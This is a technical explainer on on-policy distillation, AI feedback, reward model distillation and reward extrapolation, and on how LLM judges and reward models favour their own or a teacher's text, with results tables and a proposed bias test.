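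$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{copied}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{anchor}}(y\mid x)}\right] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{anchor}}),$$

which is the usual reward-minus-penalty objective with $\beta = 1$ and the log-ratio as the reward. The anchor policy can be any model, since it cancels.

The training step is also the same, because ordinary reinforcement learning code can minimise the reverse KL. Its gradient is the average of $(\log\pi - \log\pi_{\text{copied}})\,\nabla\log\pi$, so the developer sets the reward to $\log\pi_{\text{copied}} - \log\pi$. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that offers a training service, describes this as a one-line change to code that already has a KL penalty. The developer replaces the anchor policy with the teacher.

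The log-probability of an answer is a sum over tokens, so every token gets its own reward. If the student gives a token probability 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the reward is $\log 0.1 = -2.3$. Strictly, a token should also get credit for later rewards, because it affects what the student writes next. Most implementations leave this out, and Thinking Machines Lab found that including it did not help. But it can matter in principle. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) constructs a two-step task where the student ends with an expected reward of 1/3 if later rewards are ignored and 2/5 if they are included.

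The token rewards measure how likely the teacher is to write each token given the text before it, as an example from Thinking Machines Lab shows. A 4-billion-parameter student was asked about ice cubes in a frying pan and treated the question as arithmetic, when the right answer was zero because the ice cubes melt. The teacher's scores were low on the tokens that began each wrong line of reasoning, which is much more informative than one score for the whole answer. But the wrong final answer got no penalty, because it was predictable from the wrong reasoning before it.

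Thinking Machines Lab calls this reward "unhackable" because low divergence always means the student is doing what the teacher would probably do. This is an advantage over a trained reward model, but it guarantees only that the student resembles the teacher.

### Whose text the student learns from

The older way to distil a language model is to fine-tune the student on answers that the teacher wrote, which minimises the forward KL, from teacher to student. On-policy distillation instead minimises the reverse KL on text that the student wrote. The source of the text seems to matter more than the direction of the KL, because a student trained only on the teacher's text is not trained to recover from mistakes the teacher would not make.

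*When to Follow the Teacher* reports results for both changes, with Qwen3-1.7B as the student. Before training, this model solved 14.7% of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

| Training method | AIME 2024 | HumanEval (code) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 68.3% |
| Fine-tuning on fixed example solutions | 23.3% | 69.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on correctness alone | 22.3% | 71.8% |
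| Forward KL on the student's own text | 32.1% | 71.3% |
| Reverse KL on the student's own text | 32.6% | 68.3% |

In mathematics, switching to training on the student's own text raised scores by about nine points, while choosing between forward and reverse KL made a difference of half a point. On code, the gains were small at best, and reverse KL produced none. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026), which distils models that handle images as well as text, also found little difference between the two, with reverse KL ahead by 0.4 points.

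On-policy distillation also takes little compute. Thinking Machines Lab cites results from the Qwen3 team, who started with a student that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024 after fine-tuning on a teacher's text. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours. These figures somewhat understate the compute distillation needs, since they presumably leave out the hours spent training the teacher, but a developer who already has a teacher can ignore those hours.

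### How laboratories use it

Several large developers now use on-policy distillation or something close to it. Fu, Huang and colleagues list reports from Thinking Machines Lab and reports on Alibaba's Qwen3, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and Zhipu AI's GLM-5. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) adds DeepSeek and NVIDIA.

The 2026 reports mostly describe a version with several teachers. The developer trains a separate teacher for each field, such as mathematics, coding or tool use, mainly by reinforcement learning. A single student then answers prompts from all these fields, and the teacher for each prompt's field scores the answer. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) explicitly presents this as reinforcement learning, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), from NVIDIA, uses the same token reward. *MOPD* (2026) describes the procedure at the scale of MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion parameters.

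Rewards still matter with distillation, because the specialists usually learned from rewards before distillation merged what they learned. *Motif 3* (2026) used seven specialists and switched off the automatic graders during distillation, so that only the teachers' probabilities counted. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using twelve specialists with 250 billion parameters each, with reverse KL as the entire training objective.

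Sending each prompt to one teacher also avoids a problem with reverse KL, which can let one confidently wrong teacher nearly suppress a correct answer. Di, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* that a student trained on several teachers at once ends up with the ordinary average of their probabilities under forward KL, but a geometric average (multiply, take the root, rescale) under reverse KL. Suppose there are two possible answers, and an expert gives the correct one 99% of the time. If the other teacher guesses at 50%, the ordinary average is about 75% and the geometric average is 91%, so reverse KL keeps more of the expert's knowledge. If the other teacher gives the correct answer only once in 10,000 times, the ordinary average is still about 50%, but the geometric average falls to 9%.

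### The 2024 case against AI feedback

If a developer can train on a teacher's text, it might not need the teacher's preferences. In February 2024 this was a serious objection to much of the published work on AI feedback. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) noted in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that developers usually fine-tuned the student on answers from GPT-3.5 and then trained it on preference labels from GPT-4, which was much stronger. Any improvement in the second stage might have come from the stronger model and not from the use of preferences.

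To test this, they held the prompts fixed and changed what the strong model supplied. They took several open base models, including Llama, Mistral and Yi, and trained each in three ways:

- Fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts.
- Fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, followed by direct preference optimisation on GPT-4's labels for the other 90%. Each pair had one answer from GPT-3.5 and one from the student.
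- Fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts.

GPT-4 then compared each student's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. This should have favoured the students trained on GPT-4's preferences, because GPT-4 had labelled their training data using the same prompt.

AI feedback beat fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers, often by more than ten percentage points, with Llama 7B as the main exception. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers did as well as AI feedback or better for every base model. When GPT-4 supplied both the example answers and the labels, the preference stage added little or nothing. Results were similar with Claude in place of GPT-4.

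Sharma and colleagues explain this with a simulation that has 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers centre on the 80th percentile of quality and the student's on the 40th. Preference training compares pairs of the student's answers, so the data contains almost nothing as good as the teacher's typical answer, and reweighting the student's answers cannot reach that quality. Imitation does better even though the teacher is far from perfect. In theory, a weaker KL penalty would let the policy move further from its starting point, but also exploit errors in the learned reward.

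This explanation is plausible but incomplete. In the real experiment, half of the answers in the preference data came from the teacher, not the student. Sharma and colleagues swapped the preference data of two students. Mistral 7B won 71.1% of comparisons after training on pairs with its own answers, and 68.5% after training on pairs with Llama 7B's much weaker ones. Llama's win rate rose only from 45.0% to 47.6% when it trained on the pairs with Mistral's answers. If poor samples were the main obstacle, the swap should have made a bigger difference. The base model's capacity to learn from preferences seems to matter too.

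They did not extend the conclusion to human feedback. People find it easier to compare two detailed answers than to write one, so their preferences can be better than their writing. For a language model, comparing can take more compute than writing, because the judge has to read both answers.

Their control is still the right one, and many comparisons lack it, including the one in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. But later results limit the conclusion to students well behind their teacher, because imitation helps less as the student catches up. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, further imitation of a stronger model lowered the average score, while preference training on the same model's answers raised it. Fine-tuning on POLAR's reference answers helped only one of three policies. The 2024 experiments also fine-tuned students on fixed text, so they didn't test on-policy distillation.

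### Distilling a reward model into a policy

A reward model can also be distilled into a policy. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, proposed this as a fix for direct preference optimisation, where hard labels again set no limit on the gap between the two answers. They prove that, in a simplified setting, the loss reaches its minimum whenever the rejected answers have zero probability and the chosen ones have any probability above zero. A policy could meet these conditions by putting nearly all its probability on answers that appear nowhere in the data. The KL coefficient $\beta$ changes how quickly training approaches the minimum, but not which policies reach it.

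Their alternative is to train an ordinary reward model first and then have the policy match its score differences. For a pair of answers, the loss is

$$\left(\big[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big] - \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{anchor}}(y_1\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{anchor}}(y_2\mid x)}\right]\right)^2.$$

Every pair now has a finite target. If the reward model scores one answer one point above the other and $\beta = 0.5$, the target odds of the higher-scored answer over the other are $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the odds under the anchor policy. If the answers are varied enough, the method has the same solution as reinforcement learning against the reward model.

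The developer can also compute all the scores once, before training, and does not need to label the pairs separately. The reward model can be larger or smaller than the policy.

The policy still depends on one reward model, which may be wrong. Fisch and colleagues therefore use a family of reward models that all fit the preference data reasonably well, and train the policy to do as well as possible under whichever member gives it the least improvement. In practice, this adds another KL penalty to the loss. Reward model distillation performed similarly to direct preference optimisation when the preference data was unbiased and significantly better when it was biased, especially with the family of reward models.

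An ensemble of reward models only helps against a bias if its members don't all share it, so a developer who uses model-generated preferences should train the members on labels from different judge models.

### When a separate reward adds something

One reason to collect preferences is that the reference model may judge better than it writes, though Sharma and colleagues suspected that many models write better than they judge. A developer can check by sampling eight answers to each prompt from the reference model, having it pick the best, and asking people or a verifier to compare that pick with one of the eight chosen at random. If the picks are no better, the model's preferences probably contain little information that its text doesn't.

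The choice can also depend on the developer's access to the teacher. If the interface hides the probabilities needed for reverse KL, the developer can use a discriminator. Another option, from Agrawal and colleagues, is to use forward KL on the student's text, which requires only samples of the teacher's next token. However, the interface must let the teacher continue a partial answer supplied by the developer.

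Even with full access to the teacher, its probabilities may be a poor guide to text unlike its own. Di and colleagues list several known failures of on-policy distillation. The teacher's probabilities can favour repetitive or meaningless continuations of long student-written passages, and differences in how the two models split text into tokens can penalise good answers. A reward model that scores the finished answer avoids the token problem but has many others.

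When a student has to learn from its own mistakes, the teacher's next step is not always the right one for the student. *When to Follow the Teacher* tested this on 512 of a student's answers to mathematics problems. The experimenters replaced the student's token with the teacher's top-ranked token at the point where the two models disagreed most, then let the student finish. The change turned a wrong answer into a right one 9.6% of the time and a right answer into a wrong one 9.8% of the time. The teacher's token might start a method that the student can't finish, even if the teacher could.

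If the answers are checkable, a reward for correctness can separate the teacher's useful advice from the harmful. In the same experiments, a method that simply added such a reward to the distillation loss scored 25.0% on AIME 2024, well below distillation alone. The paper's own method weights each of the teacher's preferred tokens by an estimate of how much that token raises this particular student's chance of success. It scored 35.0% on AIME 2024 and 78.4% on held-out problems from the training source, where the better of the two plain distillation runs scored 73.2%.

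*On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (Lin, Zhao et al., 2026) uses a simpler rule. It sets a token's distillation reward to zero if the reward is negative in a correct answer or positive in a wrong one. For example, if the student gives a token probability 0.8 and the teacher gives it 0.4, ordinary distillation assigns a reward of $\log(0.4/0.8) = -0.69$, which makes the token less likely even when the answer is correct. Under the new rule, the token's reward in a correct answer is zero. This method beat plain on-policy distillation on all six of the paper's reasoning benchmarks.

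### Going past the teacher

Plain distillation aims at the teacher and stops there. Yang and colleagues proposed a way to go further, which they call reward extrapolation. They multiply the log-ratio reward by a factor $\lambda$ and leave the KL penalty as it was. The best policy is then

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{anchor}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{copied}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{anchor}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\lambda}.$$

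This policy equals the teacher when $\lambda = 1$. It lies between the anchor policy and the teacher when $\lambda$ is below 1, and continues past the teacher in the same direction when $\lambda$ is above 1. The formula has the same form as the one for training on pairs from a large and a small model, with $\lambda$ in place of $1/\beta$.

Suppose the anchor policy solves a problem 50% of the time and the teacher, which is the same model after reinforcement learning, solves it 80% of the time. The best policy solves it 85% of the time with $\lambda = 1.25$ and 94% with $\lambda = 2$. Habits grow along with skills, as they do in training on such pairs. If reinforcement learning also raised the frequency of a stock phrase from 5% to 20%, it appears in 27% of the best policy's answers with $\lambda = 1.25$ and 54% with $\lambda = 2$.

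Yang and colleagues trained specialists in mathematics and coding from Qwen3-4B and distilled them back into the original model. Of the methods they compared, only extrapolation produced a single student that beat all of the specialists, on average over seven benchmarks. Extrapolation also beat ordinary on-policy distillation when the teacher was a larger model. In that case, the results improved further when they used the teacher's own earlier version as the anchor policy, so that the log-ratio isolated what reinforcement learning had changed, but many developers will not have that version.

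Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) later got poor results with $\lambda = 1.25$ in *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination*. They tested it on four pairs of models, each a base model and the same model after reinforcement learning, and averaged the scores over three sets of competition mathematics problems.

| Base model | Before training | Teacher | Distillation ($\lambda = 1$) | Extrapolation ($\lambda = 1.25$) | Extrapolation of internal vectors |
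|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 39.0 | 55.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 | 56.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.8 | 65.6 | 59.2 | 48.8 | 66.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.0 | 13.0 | 1.1 | 7.0 | 13.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | 15.1 | 18.0 | 12.9 | 12.2 | 18.3 |

With extrapolation, the student always scored below the teacher. Li, Chen and colleagues attribute this to noise in the usual implementation, which estimates the log-ratio from only the one token the student sampled. A larger $\lambda$ multiplies the random error along with the signal. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 2 increased the variance of the token reward more than twelvefold. On the first pair, the final score fell to 46.2 at $\lambda = 2$, and the answers became longer and followed the required format less often.

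These results are not a clear refutation, because ordinary distillation also left three of the four students worse than before training. The setup evidently did not suit rewards based on single tokens. Still, the method helped in one group's experiments and lowered scores by 14 points in another's, so it is worth checking $\lambda = 1$ before adopting it.

The last column shows the alternative that Li, Chen and colleagues propose. They take the difference between the teacher's and the base model's internal vectors at each layer and train the student's vectors towards a point slightly beyond the teacher's. Computing this target for a given answer requires no sampling. The student outperformed its teacher on all four pairs, though on three of them the margin was within the normal variation between runs. The student and teacher must have started as the same model. Li, Chen and colleagues warn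 that going beyond the teacher could amplify its biases and errors.

Extrapolation adds no new information about what makes an answer good. It relies on the assumption that moving the model further in the direction reinforcement learning took it will improve its answers. Where a verifier exists, the outcome-weighted methods above are a sounder way to surpass the teacher, because they test that assumption on every answer.

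### How a better teacher can make a student worse

A small step towards a better teacher does not always improve the student. Agrawal and colleagues show this with an example that has three possible answers, where the teacher's expected reward is 0.325 and the student's is 0.275.

| Answer | True reward | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Distillation reward | Reward minus average | Student after one step |
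|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | +1.79 | +2.56 | 0.063 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | −2.20 | −1.43 | 0.386 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.50 | 0.65 | +0.26 | +1.03 | 0.552 |

The distillation reward is the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, and it averages −0.77 over the student's answers. An idealised policy-gradient step (a natural gradient step) changes each answer's probability in proportion to that probability and to the difference between the answer's distillation reward and the average. With a step size of 0.1, the student's expected reward falls from 0.275 to 0.256.

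The problem comes from the mediocre answer, which the student gives far more often than the teacher does. Reverse KL therefore removes probability from it quickly, and about 80% of that probability goes to the bad answer, mainly because the student already gives the bad answer half the time.

The damage is temporary if training continues for long enough, since the student eventually matches the teacher. If the small steps continue, the expected reward falls to about 0.23 and returns to its starting level only when the student has covered about four-fifths of the distance to the teacher, measured in log-probabilities. Real training often stops well before the student matches the teacher.

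Forward KL avoids this problem here. The same idealised step moves each probability a tenth of the way to the teacher's, giving 0.075, 0.41 and 0.515, and the expected reward rises to 0.280. Agrawal and colleagues prove that such a step raises expected reward whenever the teacher is better on average, as long as the step does not change which situations the student meets. Their method, which uses forward KL and gives tokens credit for what follows, averaged 76.1% on four science subjects with Qwen3-8B after five hours of training, against 73.0% for a reverse-KL method. In both cases the teacher was the model itself with extra feedback in its prompt. The two methods also assign credit differently, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from using forward rather than reverse KL.

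The condition about situations matters because an early token changes what the student faces next. *When to Follow the Teacher* proves that forward KL can also lower the reward when the teacher is better. Suppose a student uses a simple method on 80% of problems and succeeds with it 60% of the time. On the rest it tries a harder method and succeeds 20% of the time, for an overall rate of 52%. The teacher is just as good at the simple method but uses the harder one on 90% of problems and succeeds with it 90% of the time. If the student moves a tenth of the way towards the teacher in both its choice of method and its skill at the harder one, its overall success rate falls to 51%, because it uses the harder method more often before it has become good enough at it.

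So a teacher's higher average score does not guarantee that partial imitation will help, whichever divergence the developer uses. Even a small independent measure of quality is worth having during training.

### Which method to try first

The table assumes that the developer has already decided which model to copy.

| Situation | First method to try | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher writes much better than the student, and its text is cheap | Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | The student gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes |
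| The teacher's probabilities are available, the two models share a vocabulary, and matching the teacher is enough | On-policy distillation | The student copies the teacher's errors and may get worse before it gets better |
| Only the teacher's text is available, and fine-tuning has stopped helping | A discriminator, retrained throughout | The reward may follow style more than quality |
| The reference model judges better than it writes | Preference labels and a reward model | The judge's biases pass into the reward |
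| A good reward model exists, but running reinforcement learning is too costly | Reward model distillation, ideally from several different judges | Biases that all the reward models share |
| A program can check the answers | On-policy distillation, with the outcome deciding which of the teacher's scores to use | The check may miss qualities such as clarity |
| The aim is to pass the teacher, and nothing can check the answers | Reward extrapolation with $\lambda$ slightly above 1, compared against $\lambda = 1$ | Training may become unstable, and the teacher's bad habits grow with its skills |

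## Testing whether the reward model favours the reference model's own text

A reward built from token probabilities or a discriminator favours the reference model's text by design. A reward model trained on preference labels should score answers by quality, regardless of who wrote them. But language models acting as judges often prefer their own answers, and the reward model learns any consistent bias in their labels. This bias is difficult to test for because the reference model is usually strong, and its answers often are better.

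### Self-preference in judges

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) measured self-preference against human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight models tested. For three weaker models the difference was negative, meaning that they undervalued their own answers.

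The figure for GPT-4 is hard to interpret because people preferred its answer in 88% of these pairs. Suppose GPT-4's answer is really better in 95% of pairs and the human vote is wrong 10% of the time. People would then prefer the other answer in 14% of pairs, and they would be mistaken in about two-thirds of those. A perfect judge would agree with people 99% of the time when they chose GPT-4 and 32% of the time when they did not, giving it an apparent bias of 0.67. A comparison with human votes is only informative if people prefer each author's answer in a reasonable share of pairs.

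Wataoka and colleagues proposed that judges favour familiar text. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text's tokens higher probability. Most of the judges preferred low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, and at equal perplexity they mostly treated their own answers and other models' answers alike. If this is right, a judge's labels contain a weaker form of the log-probability reward, and the judge will also favour answers from any model that writes like it. But Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias.

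Later evidence suggests familiarity is only part of the explanation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a ratio that is above 1 when judges favour their own outputs. Among the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity, all of which were familiar text, the ratio was 1.48 on a coding benchmark but only 1.03 on a health benchmark. On the coding benchmark, it was 1.88 for outputs the judge correctly identified as its own.

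### When a model is right to prefer its own answer

Tasks with checkable answers let researchers test whether a model favours its own answers even when they are worse. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, factual questions and code. Models that were better at a task were also better at judging it, and they preferred their own answers more often, but this preference was mostly justified. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer from a pair of mathematics answers where exactly one was correct, it was right 97% of the time.

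However, when the judge's own answer was the wrong one, it still chose that answer 86% of the time. The two figures are compatible because its answer was rarely the wrong one. The judge's errors are therefore concentrated on problems the reference model cannot solve, where a correct label would be most useful to a developer.

A model that cannot solve a problem may also struggle to recognise anyone's wrong solution, so even this result does not prove favouritism. To control for this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took questions on which the judge had given the worse answer, replaced that answer with another model's equally unsuccessful one, and asked the judge to compare the answers again. On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54% of being better, compared with 34% for other models'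 wrong answers. Only 20 of the 54 percentage points were therefore specific to its own text, and that estimate comes from 20 problems.

Across 37,448 comparisons, only about a tenth of the self-preference measured by earlier methods exceeded this control, and about half of the individual results remained statistically significant. GPT-4 showed the opposite effect when judging news summaries, where it was 18 to 23 points less likely to choose its own inferior summary than another model's. The larger Qwen models still favoured their own answers to factual questions by 13 to 19 points. Self-preference therefore depends on the model and the task, so developers should measure it for the judge they use.

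For open-ended tasks, Roytburg and colleagues used other language models to judge which answer was better, but human labels are a firmer baseline. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) collected human preferences on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages and tested whether judges favoured answers from their own model family more than both the annotators and a set of control judges did. Nine of the 12 pairings of a judge with a related model showed this preference, most clearly on overall quality and on how natural the writing sounded.

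### Judges trained on another model's verdicts

The studies above tested judges on text written by the judge itself or by related models. A reward model is usually a different network from the model that labelled its data, so it would have to learn the bias from those labels. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether this happens in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B to compare two answers by writing feedback and then a verdict. They trained one version on GPT-4's feedback and verdicts, and another on GPT-3.5's for the same answers. They did this with two training sets, AutoJ and Preference Collection.

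They then tested the judges on pairs that people had compared in Chatbot Arena, and on a set called OffsetBias. In the OffsetBias pairs they used, another model had written the better answer and GPT-4 had deliberately written the worse one, for example by following a prompt to go off topic or include errors. The table shows how often each judge picked the better answer.

| Training set | Teacher | Human-judged pairs | GPT-4 wrote the worse answer |
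|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Mistral-7B) | – | 46.2% | 32.2% |
| AutoJ | GPT-3.5 | 56.5% | 26.9% |
| AutoJ | GPT-4 | 58.3% | 18.2% |
| AutoJ, only pairs where the teachers agreed | GPT-3.5 | 56.3% | 23.0% |
| AutoJ, only pairs where the teachers agreed | GPT-4 | 59.0% | 18.0% |
| Preference Collection | GPT-3.5 | 53.8% | 31.4% |
| Preference Collection | GPT-4 | 58.5% | 25.3% |
| Preference Collection, only pairs where the teachers agreed | GPT-3.5 | 53.3% | 32.0% |
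| Preference Collection, only pairs where the teachers agreed | GPT-4 | 56.2% | 24.7% |

With GPT-4 as the teacher, the judges agreed with people slightly more often, but they also wrongly preferred GPT-4's bad answers more often. Liu, Li and colleagues call this second effect teacher preference bias. The improvement in agreement with people is uncertain because the test used at most 1,000 pairs and the 1.8-point gain on AutoJ is within sampling error.

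On the rows where the teachers agreed, both judges were trained on the same verdicts, so only the written feedback differed. On AutoJ, the gap on GPT-4's bad answers shrank from 8.7 points to 5.0, but on Preference Collection it grew from 6.1 to 7.3. Much of the bias therefore comes from the feedback. In one training example, GPT-4's feedback praised citations and depth, which are typical of its own answers. A standard reward model doesn't use written feedback, so this source of bias matters only for judges that write out their reasoning.

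OffsetBias is a weak test of favouritism, however, because GPT-4 wrote all the bad answers. A judge that is easily fooled by fluent, confident text would also fail it. Mistral-7B already picked the bad answer 68% of the time before this training. Separating the two explanations would require a matching set of bad answers written by GPT-3.5. If the bias comes from the teacher, the judge trained by GPT-3.5 should do worse on that set than the judge trained by GPT-4. Liu, Li and colleagues also used only GPT-4's answers for the main test, so the size of the effect for other teachers is unknown.

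### A partial remedy

Liu, Li and colleagues' remedy brings in a second, cheaper model as an assistant. The procedure has three steps:

1. They train a small model by direct preference optimisation on pairs where GPT-4 and the assistant agree. They then use its implicit reward to discard pairs where the preferred answer does not lead by a clear margin.
2. The assistant lists serious flaws in both answers and rewrites GPT-4's feedback to take them into account.
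3. They fine-tune the judge on the remaining pairs with the new feedback.

With GPT-3.5 as the assistant, accuracy on GPT-4's bad answers rose from 18.2% to 39.1%, and accuracy on the human-judged pairs rose from 58.3% to 59.8%. Rewriting the feedback helped more than filtering the labels (33.5% against 27.4% when each was used alone). But 39.1% is still well below the 50% that guessing would give, and the result depends heavily on the margin in the first step. The chosen margin was 5, while a margin of 0 gave 27.7% and a margin of 10 gave 23.9%.

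A simpler fix did nearly as well on this test. With Qwen2.5-7B as the assistant, a judge trained only on Qwen's verdicts and feedback, without GPT-4, reached 36.0%, against 37.3% for the full procedure. The full procedure did better on the human-judged pairs (60.8% against 56.5%), which is the main reason to keep GPT-4. Asking for a list of serious flaws may also simply make the judge more careful, regardless of the answer's source.

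### Preference leakage

The bias can also distort the evaluation of the finished policy. A model that judges a policy trained on its outputs or labels may favour text that resembles its own. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named this problem and studied three relationships between the judge and the model that generated the training data: they are the same model, one was trained from the other or on its outputs, or they belong to the same family.

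To measure leakage, they trained two students from the same base model, one on answers from generator $i$ and one on answers from generator $j$. Both generators then judged the two students against each other. Let $W(i,j)$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of $i$. The leakage score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W(i,i)-A(i,j)}{A(i,j)}+\frac{W(j,j)-A(j,i)}{A(j,i)}\right],\qquad A(i,j)=\frac{W(i,i)+W(i,j)}{2}.$$

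If each judge gives its own student 60% and the other judge gives that student 40%, the score is 20%. Both judges evaluate the same answers, so a difference in quality between the students cannot by itself produce a positive score. But the score depends only on how the two judges disagree, so it cannot show which of them is biased.

With Mistral-7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for the pair GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, 16.4% for Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. The pattern was the same with a larger Qwen student. Sharing a model with the judge is therefore not enough to cause leakage. The effect appeared only in pairs that included Gemini, perhaps because GPT-4o and Llama rate similar answers highly.

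Li, Sun and colleagues used the GPT-4o and Gemini pair to compare training methods and kinds of relatedness. The scores are averages over two sets of prompts.

| What varied | Setting | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|
| Relatedness | Judge and generator are the same model | 23.6% |
| Relatedness | Generator was trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Relatedness | Generator was trained on the judge's answers, different prompts | 22.3% |
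| Relatedness | Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Relatedness | Same family, different series | 2.8% |
| Training method | Fine-tuning on the generator's answers | 23.6% |
| Training method | Direct preference optimisation on its preference labels | 5.2% |
| Training method | Examples of its answers in the prompt, no training | −2.7% |

A student trained on a model's preference labels showed less than a quarter as much leakage as one trained on its answers, which is encouraging for AI feedback. The labels teach the student which of two answers the model prefers, but it never has to reproduce the model's wording. However, this result comes from a single round of direct preference optimisation, and reinforcement learning against a reward model can push a policy much further towards whatever the labels favour. Leakage also rose with the share of the generator's answers in the training data,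 with no safe threshold.

The judges did about as well as guessing when asked to identify their students' answers. However, a small classifier could tell which of three students had written an answer 82% of the time, so the answers did contain distinctive patterns. The score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, and to 9.8% when the formatting was removed. Hiding the author is therefore not enough to prevent leakage, but it is still necessary, because *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that labels stating who wrote an answer also bias judges.

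### Style biases with other causes

A reward model that gives high scores to its reference model's long, well-organised answers may do the same for such answers from any model. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested whether four open reward models favour length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They had a language model rewrite an answer to add one of these features, then rewrite the result to remove it. The rewriting model produced both versions, so its own habits could not explain a difference in score. For each feature, three people compared the two versions in each of 100 pairs.

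Overall, the reward models disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4% of pairs, and on more than half of those that tested jargon or vagueness. They chose the version with lists 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists nearly as much, so the two disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs. A strong preference for a feature is therefore not necessarily an error.

Bharadwaj and colleagues traced some of these preferences to the training data. When only one answer in a pair used lists, it was preferred 65.5% of the time, and for jargon the figure was 54.4%. The reward models seem to have learned stronger preferences than modest imbalances like these would suggest. Across the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people.

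They describe these training labels as human choices, but most came from models. All four reward models were trained on a version of the Skywork collection, and *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) lists the annotators for its 81,973 pairs. People labelled about 17% of them, GPT-4 labelled 10%, and another reward model, ArmoRM, labelled 73%. The four reward models are therefore not a clean control for the effects of AI labels, and the experiment cannot show how much of the bias human labels alone would have caused.

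The result is still a reason not to blame the reference model too quickly. The same Llama model wrote both answers in the pairs that ArmoRM labelled, so a reward model could not learn from those labels to prefer one author over another. It could still learn to prefer lists or jargon, and it would then favour any author who uses them. It could also learn such a preference from human labels, since annotators take shortcuts too.

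Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to correct the biases. They added training pairs in which a good answer was preferred to a worse one that GPT-4o had rewritten to contain the unwanted feature. The reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with the largest improvements on vagueness and jargon. On lists, where the models had already mostly agreed with people, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. Developers should therefore check how far a model's preference for a feature differs from people's before training it away.

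### A test for inherited favouritism

A fair test has to compare the copied reward model with another one that differs only in who labelled its data. The developer trains this control from the same starting network, on the same answer pairs, with labels from people or from an unrelated model. Using the same network matters because it brings preferences of its own. The rest of the test takes five steps:

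1. **Write pairs that differ only in author.** Choose a comparison model from another family, about as strong as the reference model. Take 400 answers from a third source and have both models rewrite each one in their own words without changing the content.
2. **Add pairs with a known right answer.** Collect 400 questions on which exactly one of the two models is correct, with the reference model correct on half of them. OffsetBias lacks this balance.
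3. **Score everything without author names.** Both reward models score both sets. A judge from a third family also compares the rewritten pairs, in both orders.
4. **Have people label a sample of the rewritten pairs, with ties allowed.** Mikhailov and colleagues' annotators took about 12 minutes per pair at $25 an hour, or $5 a pair, and that included written reasons on five criteria. At that rate, 200 pairs cost $1,000.
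5. **Swap the roles.** Train another reward model on the comparison model's labels and repeat the test.

Using an outside judge makes it affordable to check all the pairs. *CoEval* (2026) describes a stricter form of this precaution, in which no judge scores a model from its own vendor. An outside judge still cannot replace the people, however. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) points out that models from different families share much of their training data, so they may also share biases.

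Suppose people choose the reference model's version in 50% of the rewritten pairs, leaving out ties, while the control chooses it in 55% and the copied reward model in 64%. The control's rate is 5 points above people's and the copy's is 14 points above, so the 9-point difference between the two reward models needs an explanation specific to the labels. If the two models disagree on a quarter of the pairs, the 95% margin of error for that difference is about 5 points with 400 pairs and 10 points with 100, so the smaller test would not detect it.

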